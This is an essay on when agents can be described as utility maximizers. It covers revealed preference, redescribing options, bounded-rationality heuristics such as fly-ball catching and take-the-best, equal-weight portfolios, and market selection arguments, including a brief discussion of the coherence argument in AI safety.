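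Economists rarely have a complete choice function to test. More often they have records of what people bought and at what prices. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on fruit and always buys the more expensive kind. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, so she buys five pears. In the second week the prices are swapped, so she buys five apples. She could have bought five apples in the first week, or five pears in the second, and had $5 left over. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must therefore prefer each basket to the other.

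*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved about such data. If the receipts contain no cycles of this kind, then some utility function that increases with the quantities fits every purchase. Usually many different functions fit the same receipts, so Andrews notes that the theorem doesn't identify a single one.

### Redescribing the options

Nearly all of these choices fit a ranking if we describe the options differently. For the voter who likes the middle, the options could be positions instead of people. She ranks "median" first, "one left of median" second, "one right of median" third, and so on. The third candidate when all five are running is then the same option as the fourth candidate after the two on the left drop out, because each is the median of those running.

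The diner's choices fit a ranking if good steak and bad steak count as different dishes. Osborne and Rubinstein give a similar case of a woman with two friends who are on bad terms. If one friend and an acquaintance hold parties, she goes to the friend's. If both friends and the acquaintance hold parties, she goes to the acquaintance's, because going to either friend's would look like taking sides. Her choices fit a ranking if "a friend's party" and "a friend's party when the other friend is also holding one" count as different options.

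These redescriptions are convincing because we know something about the people besides what they chose. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, make this point with Amartya Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. His choices violate property α if we describe the slices only by size, but they make sense once we add that he doesn't want to look greedy. Someone who knew nothing about tea parties and saw only a list of slices and choices would have no reason to think of that motive.

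In other cases, nothing about the situation justifies redescribing the options. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people to choose between a camera with a better rating and a second camera with more megapixels, and 52% chose the second. When the list also included a third camera, worse than the second in both rating and megapixels, 68% chose the second. Hardly anyone chose the third. A ranking would fit these choices if we treated the second camera as a different product when the third is also on the list. But unlike the snails, the third camera gives the buyer no information about the quality of the second.

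A redescription is also more convincing if we can test it. If the diner cares about the quality of the kitchen, he should order the steak when a friend tells him the chef is excellent, even if there are no snails on the menu. If he keeps ordering salmon until snails appear, we were wrong about why he switched.

### Several rankings instead of one

Kalai and colleagues keep the original options and allow the agent more than one ranking, as long as every choice is the best available under at least one of them. The diner needs two rankings, one for menus that include snails or frog's legs and one for menus that don't.

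With enough rankings, this works for any agent. Kalai and colleagues show that *N* − 1 rankings always suffice for *N* options. We can pick any option *b* that the agent doesn't choose from the full set and, for each other option, write a ranking with that option first and *b* second. If the agent chooses an option other than *b* from a given set, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If it chooses *b*, at least one option must be missing from the set, and *b* is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

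An explanation like this is worthless, since it supplies a new preference for nearly every choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the fewest rankings needed to explain an agent's choices. If one ranking is enough, the agent is rational in the economists' sense, and the more rankings it takes, the less the explanation is worth. They prove that as the number of options, *N*, grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings approaches zero, so almost every possible pattern of choice needs about as many rankings as any pattern could.

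Some simple heuristics are also hard to explain this way. With 1,024 options, it takes ten rankings to explain an agent that always picks the second-best and more than 832 to explain one that always picks the median, even though "take the one in the middle" is a very short rule. The number of rankings measures how far an agent is from maximizing, not how complicated or unpredictable it is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude, and suggest that picking the median is better explained by two opposed considerations that the agent balances every time.

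### Utility functions over whole histories

If we can redescribe options however we like, we can go much further than the example of good and bad steak. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this freedom to criticize the coherence argument, objecting that any behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds his objection broadly correct, though the issue is more complicated than he allowed.

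The objection relies on the construction used for the twitching creature, a utility function over whole histories that assigns higher utility to those in which the agent does what it would have done anyway. The same construction works for the taxi passenger, the voter who likes the middle, and a robot that acts at random, as long as the robot's history includes its random draws.

The taxi passenger has then done nothing wrong by her utility function, so we can't say she followed a dominated strategy. We also can't infer that an agent will gather resources or resist interference from the fact that some utility function fits its behavior, because one also fits the twitching creature, which does neither. To draw any of these conclusions, we have to know something about what the utility function is defined over.

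Most replies to Shah accept the construction and restrict the utility function. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does this by letting utility depend only on the final state. Suppose a robot is in a kitchen, a hall or a study. Each minute it can stay where it is or go to either of the other rooms, and it always stays. Utility depends only on which room it is in at noon.

The robot stays in whichever room it starts in, even though it could move to another. If it is maximizing utility, staying in the kitchen means the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, and staying in the hall means the hall is at least as good as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the study. The only utility function that fits therefore assigns all three rooms the same value, and under that function any behavior would maximize utility.

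The theorem generalizes this example. If conflicts among an agent's choices connect all the final states, directly or through a chain, only equal values fit those choices. If the conflicts connect only some of the states, those must have equal values and the others can differ. The result also holds roughly for roughly optimal agents. If the robot can fall short of the best possible result by some small amount, the values of the rooms can differ by no more than that amount.

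The result depends entirely on this restriction. If each move uses a little battery and the robot's utility function can count battery charge along the way, staying put is an excellent policy. The post acknowledges this, and adds that any policy is optimal for some utility function if we can value earlier moments however we like. The post also leaves out uncertainty, and its proof fails for agents that don't know exactly what state they are in, which real agents rarely know.

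Restricting utility to the final state may also restrict less than it seems to. If the robot has an odometer, ending in the kitchen with a reading of zero is a different final state from ending there with a reading of twenty meters. A robot that never moves is then maximizing a utility function that favors low readings. If an agent leaves a complete record of what it did, preferences about its whole history can be expressed as preferences about the final state. So before we look at what the agent does, we also have to decide which features of the final state count.

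Another way to restrict the utility function is to require it to be simple. The easiest way to predict the twitching creature is to say that it twitches. We could instead describe the entire world, add a utility function that rewards every twitch, and work out that the creature will twitch, but this would take far longer and predict nothing more. By contrast, we can predict a lot about how a strong chess program will play in new positions from the short description "it tries to win", whereas working through its code by hand could take years. On this view, we should call an agent a maximizer only if a utility function gives us the shortest or easiest way to predict it.

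Simple functions over outcomes do exclude most behavior, as the counts of choice functions suggest. But the easiest way to predict a system depends on who is predicting it. Someone who has no idea how a laptop works may do best by treating it as a creature that wants things, and this doesn't make the laptop dangerous. A function can also be short to write down yet too hard for any real agent to maximize.

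A narrower form of Shah's objection survives these replies. The claim that an agent has a simple utility function over outcomes is substantive, so it needs evidence. The toy theorem assumes that only the final state matters. Training an AI system by rewarding its results may be a good reason to think it will care about results, but that reason doesn't follow from the theorem. According to a footnote to the post, Shah knew his argument could mislead on its own and was using it to make a different point. AI Impacts also argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments imply a force toward behavior that consistently makes certain outcomes more likely.

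### Which as-if claim each result supports

We can use property α to test the outcome as-if claim by listing the options in advance, recording what the agent picks from each set, and checking for violations. Like the employer, the satisficer is guaranteed to pass only while its search order and aspiration level stay the same, so the proof doesn't support the stable as-if claim. The cruder function, which only separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones, still meets the stable claim when the search order changes, but predicting the agent's choice then depends mostly on knowing that order.

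Redescription can support any of the three claims, depending on when we do it. We can settle on the description "she likes the middle position" today and use it to predict how she will vote among candidates who haven't yet entered politics. If it keeps working, it supports the stable claim. If we need a new description after every surprise, we have supported only the weak claim. Shah's construction supports only the weak claim, because we can't write down the utility function until we know what the agent would do in every history. A set of rankings doesn't support any claim about a single utility function over the original options, but it can still be useful if we know which ranking applies when, as we do with the diner.

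Even an agent that meets the stable claim may not be doing well. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who, like the person who always picks the most painful option, acts as if he were trying to minimize his own happiness, which we can measure perfectly. He might have a mental problem, or he might be following a rule of thumb unrelated to what he wants. His choices are consistent in the sense of property α, so Osborne and Rubinstein's method for money-pumping agents who violate that property would not work on him. Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to treat his choices as a guide to his well-being.

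Andrews has a practical reason to worry about such cases. He proposes training language models to be more consistent by penalizing them when their answers violate conditions like Afriat's. Developers wouldn't have to specify a model's preferences, since any consistent set of answers would avoid the penalty. But he warns that the beliefs and utility function that fit a consistent model "could be terrible", so developers would still need other methods to give it good ones. If the unhappy man's objective function is happiness, his revealed utility function is that function with the sign reversed, yet he would avoid the penalty too.

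## Simon's scissors: how the environment contributes to success

The employer who interviewed alphabetically hired Baker and never met Clark, the best candidate. If Clark's surname had been Aaronson, the employer would have found the best person at her first interview. Her rule, standard and scores would have been the same, so we can't explain how well she did by studying her alone.

In 1990, Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment, such as the order of the candidates, and the other is what the agent can compute. In Simon's view, we need both to explain behavior.

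Simon used the scissors metaphor flexibly, and Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds three versions of bounded rationality in his work. Simon is best known for the adaptive version, which is about how agents with limited abilities adapt to their surroundings. The other two, cognitive-driven and environment-driven, each emphasize one blade over the other.

Simon's story of an ant on a beach emphasizes the environment. The ant's path home winds because the beach is uneven, not because the ant is complicated. If we knew the beach and the ant's destination, we could predict much of the path without knowing much about ants. This suits the as-if view, which also tries to predict behavior from a goal and a situation. But Miłkowski points out in *Models of Environment* that Simon's models also include an inner architecture that limits how the agent can adapt. The architecture stays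 the same when the environment changes, so we need it to explain behavior in any environment.

### A foraging organism

Simon concentrated on the agent in his 1955 paper and promised a sequel about the environment, which he published a year later. In it he imagined an organism that lives in a huge branching maze, with food at a few scattered junctions. The organism wanders at random until it sees food, then goes straight there and eats. If it has time left before it needs another meal, it rests.

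Its chance of survival depends on four numbers. In the maze, *p* is the fraction of junctions with food and *d* is the number of paths leading on from each junction. The organism can see *v* moves ahead and can make at most *H* moves between meals without starving. Each move brings *dᵛ* new junctions into view. The organism has to see food within *H* − *v* moves, because it may need another *v* moves to reach it. The probability that it starves before its next meal is therefore (1 − *p*) raised to the power (*H* − *v*) × *dᵛ*.

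In Simon's example, one junction in 10,000 has food, and ten paths lead on from each junction. The organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves in which to spot food. It sees 1,000 new junctions per move, or 100,000 in all, so by the formula its risk of starving is about 1 in 22,000. An organism that could see only its own junction would check 100 junctions and starve 99% of the time. Seeing three moves ahead therefore removes nearly all the risk in this environment, and seeing further would help very little.

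Simon then gave the organism other needs, such as water. It can keep a separate store for each need and look for more of whatever runs low. If two stores run low, it can attend first to the shortage that would kill it sooner. This works as long as the stores are large enough for it to meet one need without dying of another. It never has to work out how much water a meal is worth. Simon concluded that we can explain how the organism survives without attributing a utility function to it.

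A defender of the as-if view could accept this as a point about how the organism works internally and still describe it as maximizing its chance of survival. In Simon's maze, that description nearly fits the results, because no other way of searching could improve the organism's chance of reaching its next meal by more than 1 in 22,000. It is a less reliable guide to the organism's choices. Suppose the hungry organism sees food two moves to the left, and food next to water three moves to the right. It goes left because that food is nearest, whereas a maximizer might go right to avoid a separate search for water.

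The organism can also stop being well suited to its maze. If a drought leaves food at only one junction in 100,000, the same formula gives a 37% chance of starving before the next meal. An agent that maximized its chance of survival would now change how it searched, perhaps by following tracks or remembering where it had been. Simon's organism would go on wandering at random. Anyone who had inferred from its excellent record that it maximized survival would wrongly predict that it would change its search too. Its success therefore supports at most the outcome as-if claim, not the stable one.

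### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder could catch a ball by estimating its position and velocity, computing where it will land and running there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that the outfielder could also catch it by watching an angle.

Suppose the ball is in the air for *T* seconds and lands *R* meters from the batter, and the fielder starts *D* meters beyond that point. If she runs in at the steady speed that gets her there just in time, the horizontal gap between her and the ball shrinks from *R* + *D* to zero in proportion to the time left, *T* − *t*. Without air resistance, the ball's height after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by the gap, so *T* − *t* cancels, leaving *gTt*/[2(*R* + *D*)], which rises at a constant rate.

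So she can adjust her running to keep the tangent rising steadily, without knowing where the ball will land. Suppose it will land 60 meters away after four seconds, and she is standing at 72 meters. If she runs in at 3 meters per second, the tangent is 0.27 after one second, 0.54 after two and 0.82 after three. If she stands still, it is 0.26, 0.47 and 0.54. The rise is slowing, so she can tell that the ball will drop in front of her. Gigerenzer describes a simpler rule, which is to keep the angle of gaze itself constant as she runs. This works once the ball is on its way down, because her horizontal distance from the ball must then shrink in proportion to its height.

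Someone who controls the angle reaches the landing point at the same moment as the ball, and often runs along a curve if the ball is off to one side. Computing the landing point would let them sprint straight there and wait. In an experiment by Peter McLeod and colleagues, balls flew 15 meters in three seconds, and people who started about 6 meters from the landing point ran in curves, as the angle rules predict.

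The path isn't conclusive, though, because a careful fielder who predicted the landing point might also hold back in case the wind caught the ball. The rival theories predict similar paths for ordinary fly balls, so experimenters had to change the environment to tell them apart. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had people catch virtual balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. The catchers moved as Chapman's rule predicted, not as they would have if they had been running to a computed landing point.

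People can predict too. They look ahead to where a thrown tennis ball will bounce, and the best outfielders can turn their backs on a fly ball, run to the landing point and turn around to wait for it.

### Catching rules as optimal control

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) argues that a maximizer with human limits on vision and movement would follow the angle rules. Its simulated catcher chooses how hard to push off and where to look. The ball's flight is partly unpredictable, and the catcher sees the ball less clearly when it is far away or off to one side. The catcher also reacts with a delay and runs more slowly backward than forward. It minimizes the sum of its expected distance from the ball at the end, its uncertainty about the ball at the end and along the way, and the energy it uses. At each step it plans the whole run, makes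 the first move, looks again and replans.

When Belousov and colleagues recreated McLeod's setup, the simulated catcher's movements fitted Chapman's rule and three other catching heuristics about as closely as people's had. The tangent rose steadily, and the compass direction from the catcher to the ball stayed within about five degrees. When the flight is hard to predict, an early forecast of it is little better than a guess, so the best plan is to keep watching the ball.

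They then sent the ball over the catcher's head, too far to reach by running backward. The catcher turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked back only when it was close to the landing point. None of the four heuristics fitted this run.

This is better evidence for the as-if view than a utility function reconstructed afterward, because a single cost function covers both the watching and the turning away. If people do the same in the same circumstances, the stable claim would pass a real test. But the overhead catch is a simulation, and Belousov and colleagues support it only with general observations of players' behavior. They also had to add the cost of uncertainty along the way by hand, though they argue that a fuller model would produce it. That cost gives the catcher an extra reason to watch the ball. According to *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), the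 best way to pursue a target ranges from heading for its future position to chasing its current one, depending on the costs. So if we choose the costs after seeing the path, we can make many different paths look optimal.

*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches in simulations. Balls were launched at 20 to 40 meters per second, with catchers starting up to 15 meters on either side of the landing point. In ideal conditions, good versions of both approaches caught nearly every ball. When the catchers that relied on prediction had the wrong model of air resistance, they missed, while those that watched angles coped. Strong random disturbances hurt the angle-watching catchers more. Belousov and colleagues' catcher, one of those that relied on prediction, also missed when it left out air resistance.

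In another experiment, Höfer and colleagues gave a learning program an 18-pixel camera and rewarded it for ending up close to the ball. They included air resistance but no random noise. The program learned a rule very similar to Chapman's, and its best version gave the same movement commands as a hand-built version of that rule 89% of the time. But every ball in training had come from the same side, and the learned rule didn't work for balls from the other side. A catcher that worked out its movements from the goal of catching the ball would have mirrored its movements for those balls.

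### Take-the-best against regression

A fielder who watches the angle of the ball does about as well as one who calculates where it will land. In some prediction problems, people using simple rules do better than people who fit an optimizing model to the same data.

Suppose we want to guess which of two houses sold for more, using clues such as the number of bedrooms and the size of the garage. With *take-the-best*, we check the most reliable clue first. If it favors one house, we pick that house and stop. Otherwise, we check the next clue. With *tallying*, we count how many clues favor each house and pick the one with more. *Linear regression* gives each clue the weight that best fits past sales, allowing for overlap between clues.

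Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods in 1999 on 20 datasets, covering subjects from house prices to the fertility of fish. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68%, below take-the-best at 71% and tallying at 69%. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. The comparison put regression at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had reduced each clue to whether it was above or below the median.

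Which method predicts better depends on the amount of data available for fitting. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love reanalyzed the house prices, which cover 22 houses and so 231 possible pairs. They repeatedly fitted take-the-best and regression to a random selection of pairs and tested them on the rest. Take-the-best was more accurate when fitted to 20 pairs, and regression was more accurate when fitted to 100.

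The usual explanation is a trade-off between *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the error that would remain if we averaged a method's estimates over many samples, and variance is how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, plus noise that no method can remove.

For example, suppose one clue should get 0.2 more weight than another. If we treat them as equal, we are off by 0.2 every time, for a squared error of 0.04. If we estimate the difference from data, we have no bias, but our estimate varies from sample to sample. If its variance is 1 divided by the number of cases, our average squared error is 0.05 with 20 cases, which is worse than treating the clues as equal, and 0.01 with 100 cases, which is much better.

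So the success of take-the-best depends on both the reliability of the clues and how much experience the agent has had. An agent that keeps using it after seeing a hundred sales will fall behind one that switches to regression.

### Equal weighting against portfolio optimization

Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between expected return and risk. Investors who use his method have to use past returns to estimate each asset's expected return, its variance and its covariance with every other asset. They could instead put an equal share into each asset, which requires no estimates.

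In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimizing models on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than equal weighting. In the main tests, they re-estimated each model every month from the previous 120 months of returns and used it to invest for the next month. They measured success partly by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average excess return over a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

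Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, reports monthly Sharpe ratios for a dataset of American industry sectors. With perfect hindsight, Markowitz's method would have achieved 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting. Using only the data available at the time, it achieved 0.08. For a set of international stock indexes, Markowitz's method had a ratio of 0.21 with hindsight and −0.07 without it, compared with 0.13 for equal weighting.

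Small errors in the estimates can produce absurd portfolios. Suppose two assets each return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. An investor should split her money equally between them. But if she overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, she would put 635% of her money into it under Markowitz's method, and fund this by selling short 535% in the second. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with 25 assets, she would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before the basic method could be expected to beat equal weighting, and about 500 years with 50 assets.

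Some economists object that the research design put Markowitz's method at a disadvantage, as *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) reports. An investor who optimizes but aims only for the same expected return as the equal-weight portfolio beats that portfolio on most of the same datasets.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with returns up to 2023 and again found no strategy that reliably beat equal weighting on every dataset, though more strategies than before beat it on at least one. Markowitz's basic method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one set of American portfolios, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting, but on a set of industries it had 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weighting.

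Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, starts from the fact that a portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when each asset's expected return above the safe rate is proportional to its covariance with the portfolio. Equal weighting is therefore optimal in exactly those markets where this condition holds for the equally weighted portfolio. Every other way of dividing the money is also optimal in some possible market, so, as with the weak as-if claim, we learn nothing about a particular investor from this. Her success depends on whether her rule suits her actual market.

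An equal split would be exactly optimal only by coincidence, but a split that is close to optimal loses little. Suppose two assets each have a standard deviation of 20%, their correlation is 0.5, and their expected returns above the safe rate are 8% and 7%. A 60/40 split maximizes the Sharpe ratio, and an equal split lowers it by only about 0.7%. If the returns are 8% and 6%, the best split is 71/29 and an equal split lowers the ratio by about 2.9%, so doubling the gap between the returns roughly quadruples the loss. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), many real markets are close to the condition under which equal weighting is best, though optimized weights become more competitive over longer horizons.

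In such markets, the equal-weight investor, like the billiard player who always took the 90% shot, does almost as well as a maximizer while making different choices.

### Heuristics as limiting cases of optimal models

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression, but deny that the rules succeed because they ignore information. They describe the rules as extreme cases of Bayesian inference, in which an agent starts with a *prior*, the beliefs it holds before seeing the data, and updates those beliefs as the data come in.

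For tallying, the prior is that each clue's weight is probably close to zero and that we already know which way each clue points. A stronger prior pulls the estimated weights closer to zero and makes them more alike, so the ratio between any two weights approaches one as the prior's strength goes to infinity. Only the ratios matter when we choose between two houses, so in the limit we are just counting clues. With a prior of no strength, the method is close to ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best in a similar way, from a prior that reduces the effect of overlap between clues.

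Parpart and colleagues tested priors of many strengths on the 20 datasets, and in every dataset some intermediate strength beat both extremes. The example of the two clues shows how this can happen. With 20 cases, we could estimate the difference in weight and then halve it. The squared bias would be 0.01 and the variance 0.0125, so the total error would be 0.0225, about half that of either original method. With 100 cases, it would be better to keep 80% of the estimate than to halve it. They conclude that the best method always uses all the relevant information, but gives some of it less weight.

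This is a sound argument against the idea that throwing away information is good in itself, but it is less helpful to an agent who has to choose a method. The guarantee that a Bayesian can't lose by using more data applies only if her model and prior are right. The tests show that a good strength existed for each dataset, but they don't show that someone with 20 house sales could have found it. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the best setting depends on the environment, and they leave open whether a brain could carry out the intermediate methods. Several of the 14 investment models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested were designed to temper the estimates in this way, yet they didn't consistently beat equal weighting.

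Heuristics may also approximate Bayesian inference by using simplified data. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) models how people judge what causes what from the timing of events. In this model, people do approximate Bayesian inference on simple counts instead of the full data. The model matches their judgments at least as well as a full Bayesian model or earlier heuristic models.

Even if Parpart and colleagues are right, their result supports the as-if view less than it seems to. We can describe someone who tallies as maximizing her expected number of correct guesses, given a prior so strong that no evidence could persuade her that one clue matters more than another. That description fits her in every environment, so it is a kind of stable as-if claim. But we can predict only that she will keep tallying from it, and it will still fit her when she has seen a thousand house sales and tallying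 has become a poor way to guess.

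## Whether selection favors maximizers

A house buyer who still tallies clues after a thousand sales will guess worse than a rival who has switched to regression, so she will tend to lose money and his business will tend to grow. The selection argument, which Friedman used for firms, generalizes from cases like this. On this argument, agents follow different rules for different reasons, but those whose rules happen to maximize returns prosper, and the rest shrink and disappear. Eventually most of the remaining agents behave like maximizers, even if none of them tried to maximize. If this is right, it also explains why successful agents would avoid dominated strategies, as the coherence argument requires.

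### What a firm needs to survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave an earlier version of the argument with a weaker conclusion. A firm survives if it makes a positive profit, and to do that it only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. Alchian didn't think a firm facing uncertainty could use "maximize profits" as a guide, because each action has a range of possible results, and the action with the higher average may also risk the largest loss.

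Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even if she knows nothing about how they chose. The remaining drivers were lucky, though we might call them foresighted.

Even very long survival can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and a dozen after a thousand, though the expected numbers are nearer 80 and 8. So we can't infer much from a firm's surviving a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

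Alchian then gave his firms some purpose. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup, and their mistakes in copying sometimes turn out to be improvements. They also experiment, but he doubted that this would lead them to the best position. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

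### Winter's conditions

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined when selection would lead to profit-maximizing behavior. Firms' decision rules have to be heritable, meaning that a successful firm keeps its rule as it grows, or that others copy it accurately. If firms drew lots for their prices every year, this year's winners would be no more likely than other firms to win next year. The rules also have to vary enough to include maximizing ones, because selection can't favor maximizers in an industry that has none. Finally, the environment has to be stable enough for the best rule to stay the best.

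Finally, selection needs enough time. Suppose the firms with the best rule start with 1% of an industry's capital and grow by 2% a year, while the others grow by 1%. They will need about 466 years to hold half the capital.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by Nelson and Winter in which selection favors maximizers. All firms have access to the same technology, prices are fixed, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. The same rule is therefore always the most profitable, and the firms that follow it come to dominate the market.

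But when firms grow, they usually change prices, and a rule that was profitable for a few small firms may not be for many large ones. In a 2002 model that allowed for this, Blume and Easley found that only profit maximizers remain if the economy settles down. It may never settle down, though, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had warned in 1957 that if selection is our reason for believing in profit maximization, we should build our models on selection itself.

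### A repeated bet

Even when all of Winter's conditions hold, selection may favor agents who maximize something other than their expected returns. Suppose gamblers can repeatedly bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands in their favor 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on each toss maximizes her expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches 38 times her starting wealth after 20 rounds. But she has money left by then only if she wins every toss, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. If she does, she has over a million times what she started with.

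A gambler who stakes 20% of his money each round has 1.2 times as much after a win and 0.8 times as much after a loss. In a typical 20 rounds he wins 12 and loses 8, and ends up with about 1.5 times his starting wealth. Over the long run his money grows about 2% a round, which is faster than with any other fixed percentage. With a stake of 10% it would grow 1.5% a round, with 40% it would slowly shrink, and with 60% it would shrink about 8% a round.

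The long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers. For a stake of *f*, that average is 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*), which is highest when *f* is 0.2. Choosing the stake this way is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. After enough rounds, the gamblers who stake about a fifth will have nearly all the money, and they will look like people maximizing the expected logarithm of their wealth, though some may have followed advice to stake a fifth without doing the calculation.

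The gambler who staked everything was just as consistent. Her preferences satisfy all four expected utility axioms, with utility equal to wealth, and she went broke because she maximized expected wealth. So selection doesn't favor expected utility maximizers in general, even in this simple setting.

Selection also takes time to work. If a million gamblers each stake everything on their own coins, about 37 of them will still have money after 20 rounds. Together they will have about 38 million times one gambler's starting wealth, compared with about 2.2 million times for a million gamblers who stake 20%. After 40 rounds, though, the chance that any of the all-in gamblers still has money is about 1 in 750.

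The survivors also need not keep behaving like maximizers of log wealth when the bets change. If the chance of winning drops to 55%, someone who really maximizes log wealth will cut his stake to 10%, while someone who stakes a fifth out of habit will carry on, and her wealth will stop growing. If the chance of winning had varied all along, people who always stake a fifth would have lost ground to people who adjust, for instance by staking the difference between their chances of winning and losing. That rule matches the Kelly rule for every favorable bet at even odds. But if a win pays two to one and the chance of winning is 60%, the rule gives a stake of 20%, and the Kelly stake is 40%. Selection can only produce a match over the range of bets the gamblers have faced.

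### Why profit-maximizing firms fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that something similar can happen to firms. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random. Its manager decides how much risk to take and how much to pay out in dividends, and the firm fails if it runs out of capital. Profit is the expected value of all the firm's dividends, discounted at the market interest rate. They assume that every course of action carries some risk, and that each extra dollar of capital raises the highest expected earnings available by less than the interest on a dollar.

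Under these assumptions, a profit-maximizing manager builds the firm's capital up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because the owners can do better with the extra money elsewhere. Since the capital available to absorb losses never exceeds that level, a run of losses eventually exhausts it. The firm is therefore certain to fail, and its expected lifetime is finite.

Firms that pay out less can last forever. Suppose a firm starts with $100 million and earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The probability that it never fails is 1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*], where *m* is its average yearly earnings, *w* its yearly dividend, *y* its starting capital and *s* the variance of its yearly earnings. That probability is 63% if the firm pays out $8 million a year and 92% if it pays out $5 million.

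The profit-maximizing manager met the owners' objective as well as possible, even though the firm disappeared. At 5% interest, a dollar of dividends due in a hundred years is worth less than a cent today, so the owners lose very little if the firm isn't there to pay it.

Dutta and Radner show that investors won't necessarily stop funding firms that don't maximize profits. If some firms are more productive than others, the managers of the better ones can pay investors the going rate of return and still pursue other goals, including survival. As long as some managers do this, nearly all the firms left after a long time will be ones that didn't maximize profits, even if new profit maximizers keep arriving. The selection argument works in this model only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

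The result depends on firms going bankrupt when their capital runs out. Dutta and Radner argue that this is reasonable if raising new money is costly and becomes costlier each time. They didn't model takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard capital. The theorem also concerns the very long run, and a finite expected lifetime could still be several centuries. The theorem is a better reason to doubt that a firm's survival shows it maximizes profit than to expect any particular profit-maximizing firm to fail soon.

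### Which traders keep their money

Financial markets look like a better case for the selection argument, since traders with accurate beliefs can take money directly from the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that this happens in some markets. Their main result is about *complete markets*, in which people can trade on every possible event.

Suppose it rains on 60% of days, independently of the day before. Ann believes the chance of rain is 60%, and Bob believes it is 50%. They start out equally rich, save the same share of their wealth, and maximize the expected logarithm of what they consume. Each day Ann puts 60% of her savings on rain and 40% on dry weather, and Bob puts half on each. Rain multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and dry weather multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The 20% gambler had the same multipliers,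 so the ratio grows by about 2% a day, and after about 230 days Ann will typically be a hundred times richer than Bob. The price of a contract that pays $1 if it rains starts at 55 cents, the average of their beliefs, and approaches the correct 60 cents as her share of their combined wealth grows.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index for such cases. It is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, minus the distance between the trader's beliefs and the truth. That distance, measured by relative entropy, is 0 for Ann and about 0.02 for Bob. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's ends up with nothing, whatever their attitude to risk.

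Patience can therefore make up for bad beliefs. If Ann gives tomorrow's consumption 95% of the weight of today's, and Bob gives it 98%, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Bob ends up with all the wealth, and the contract's price settles at the wrong value, 50 cents.

The theorem's most important assumption for the as-if debate is that all these traders maximize expected utility from the start. It therefore shows which maximizers survive, but not whether maximizers outlast other traders. The theorem also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds. If they grow without limit, survival also depends on the shape of a trader's utility function. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that this shape can affect survival even in a bounded economy if each trader is a tiny part of it.

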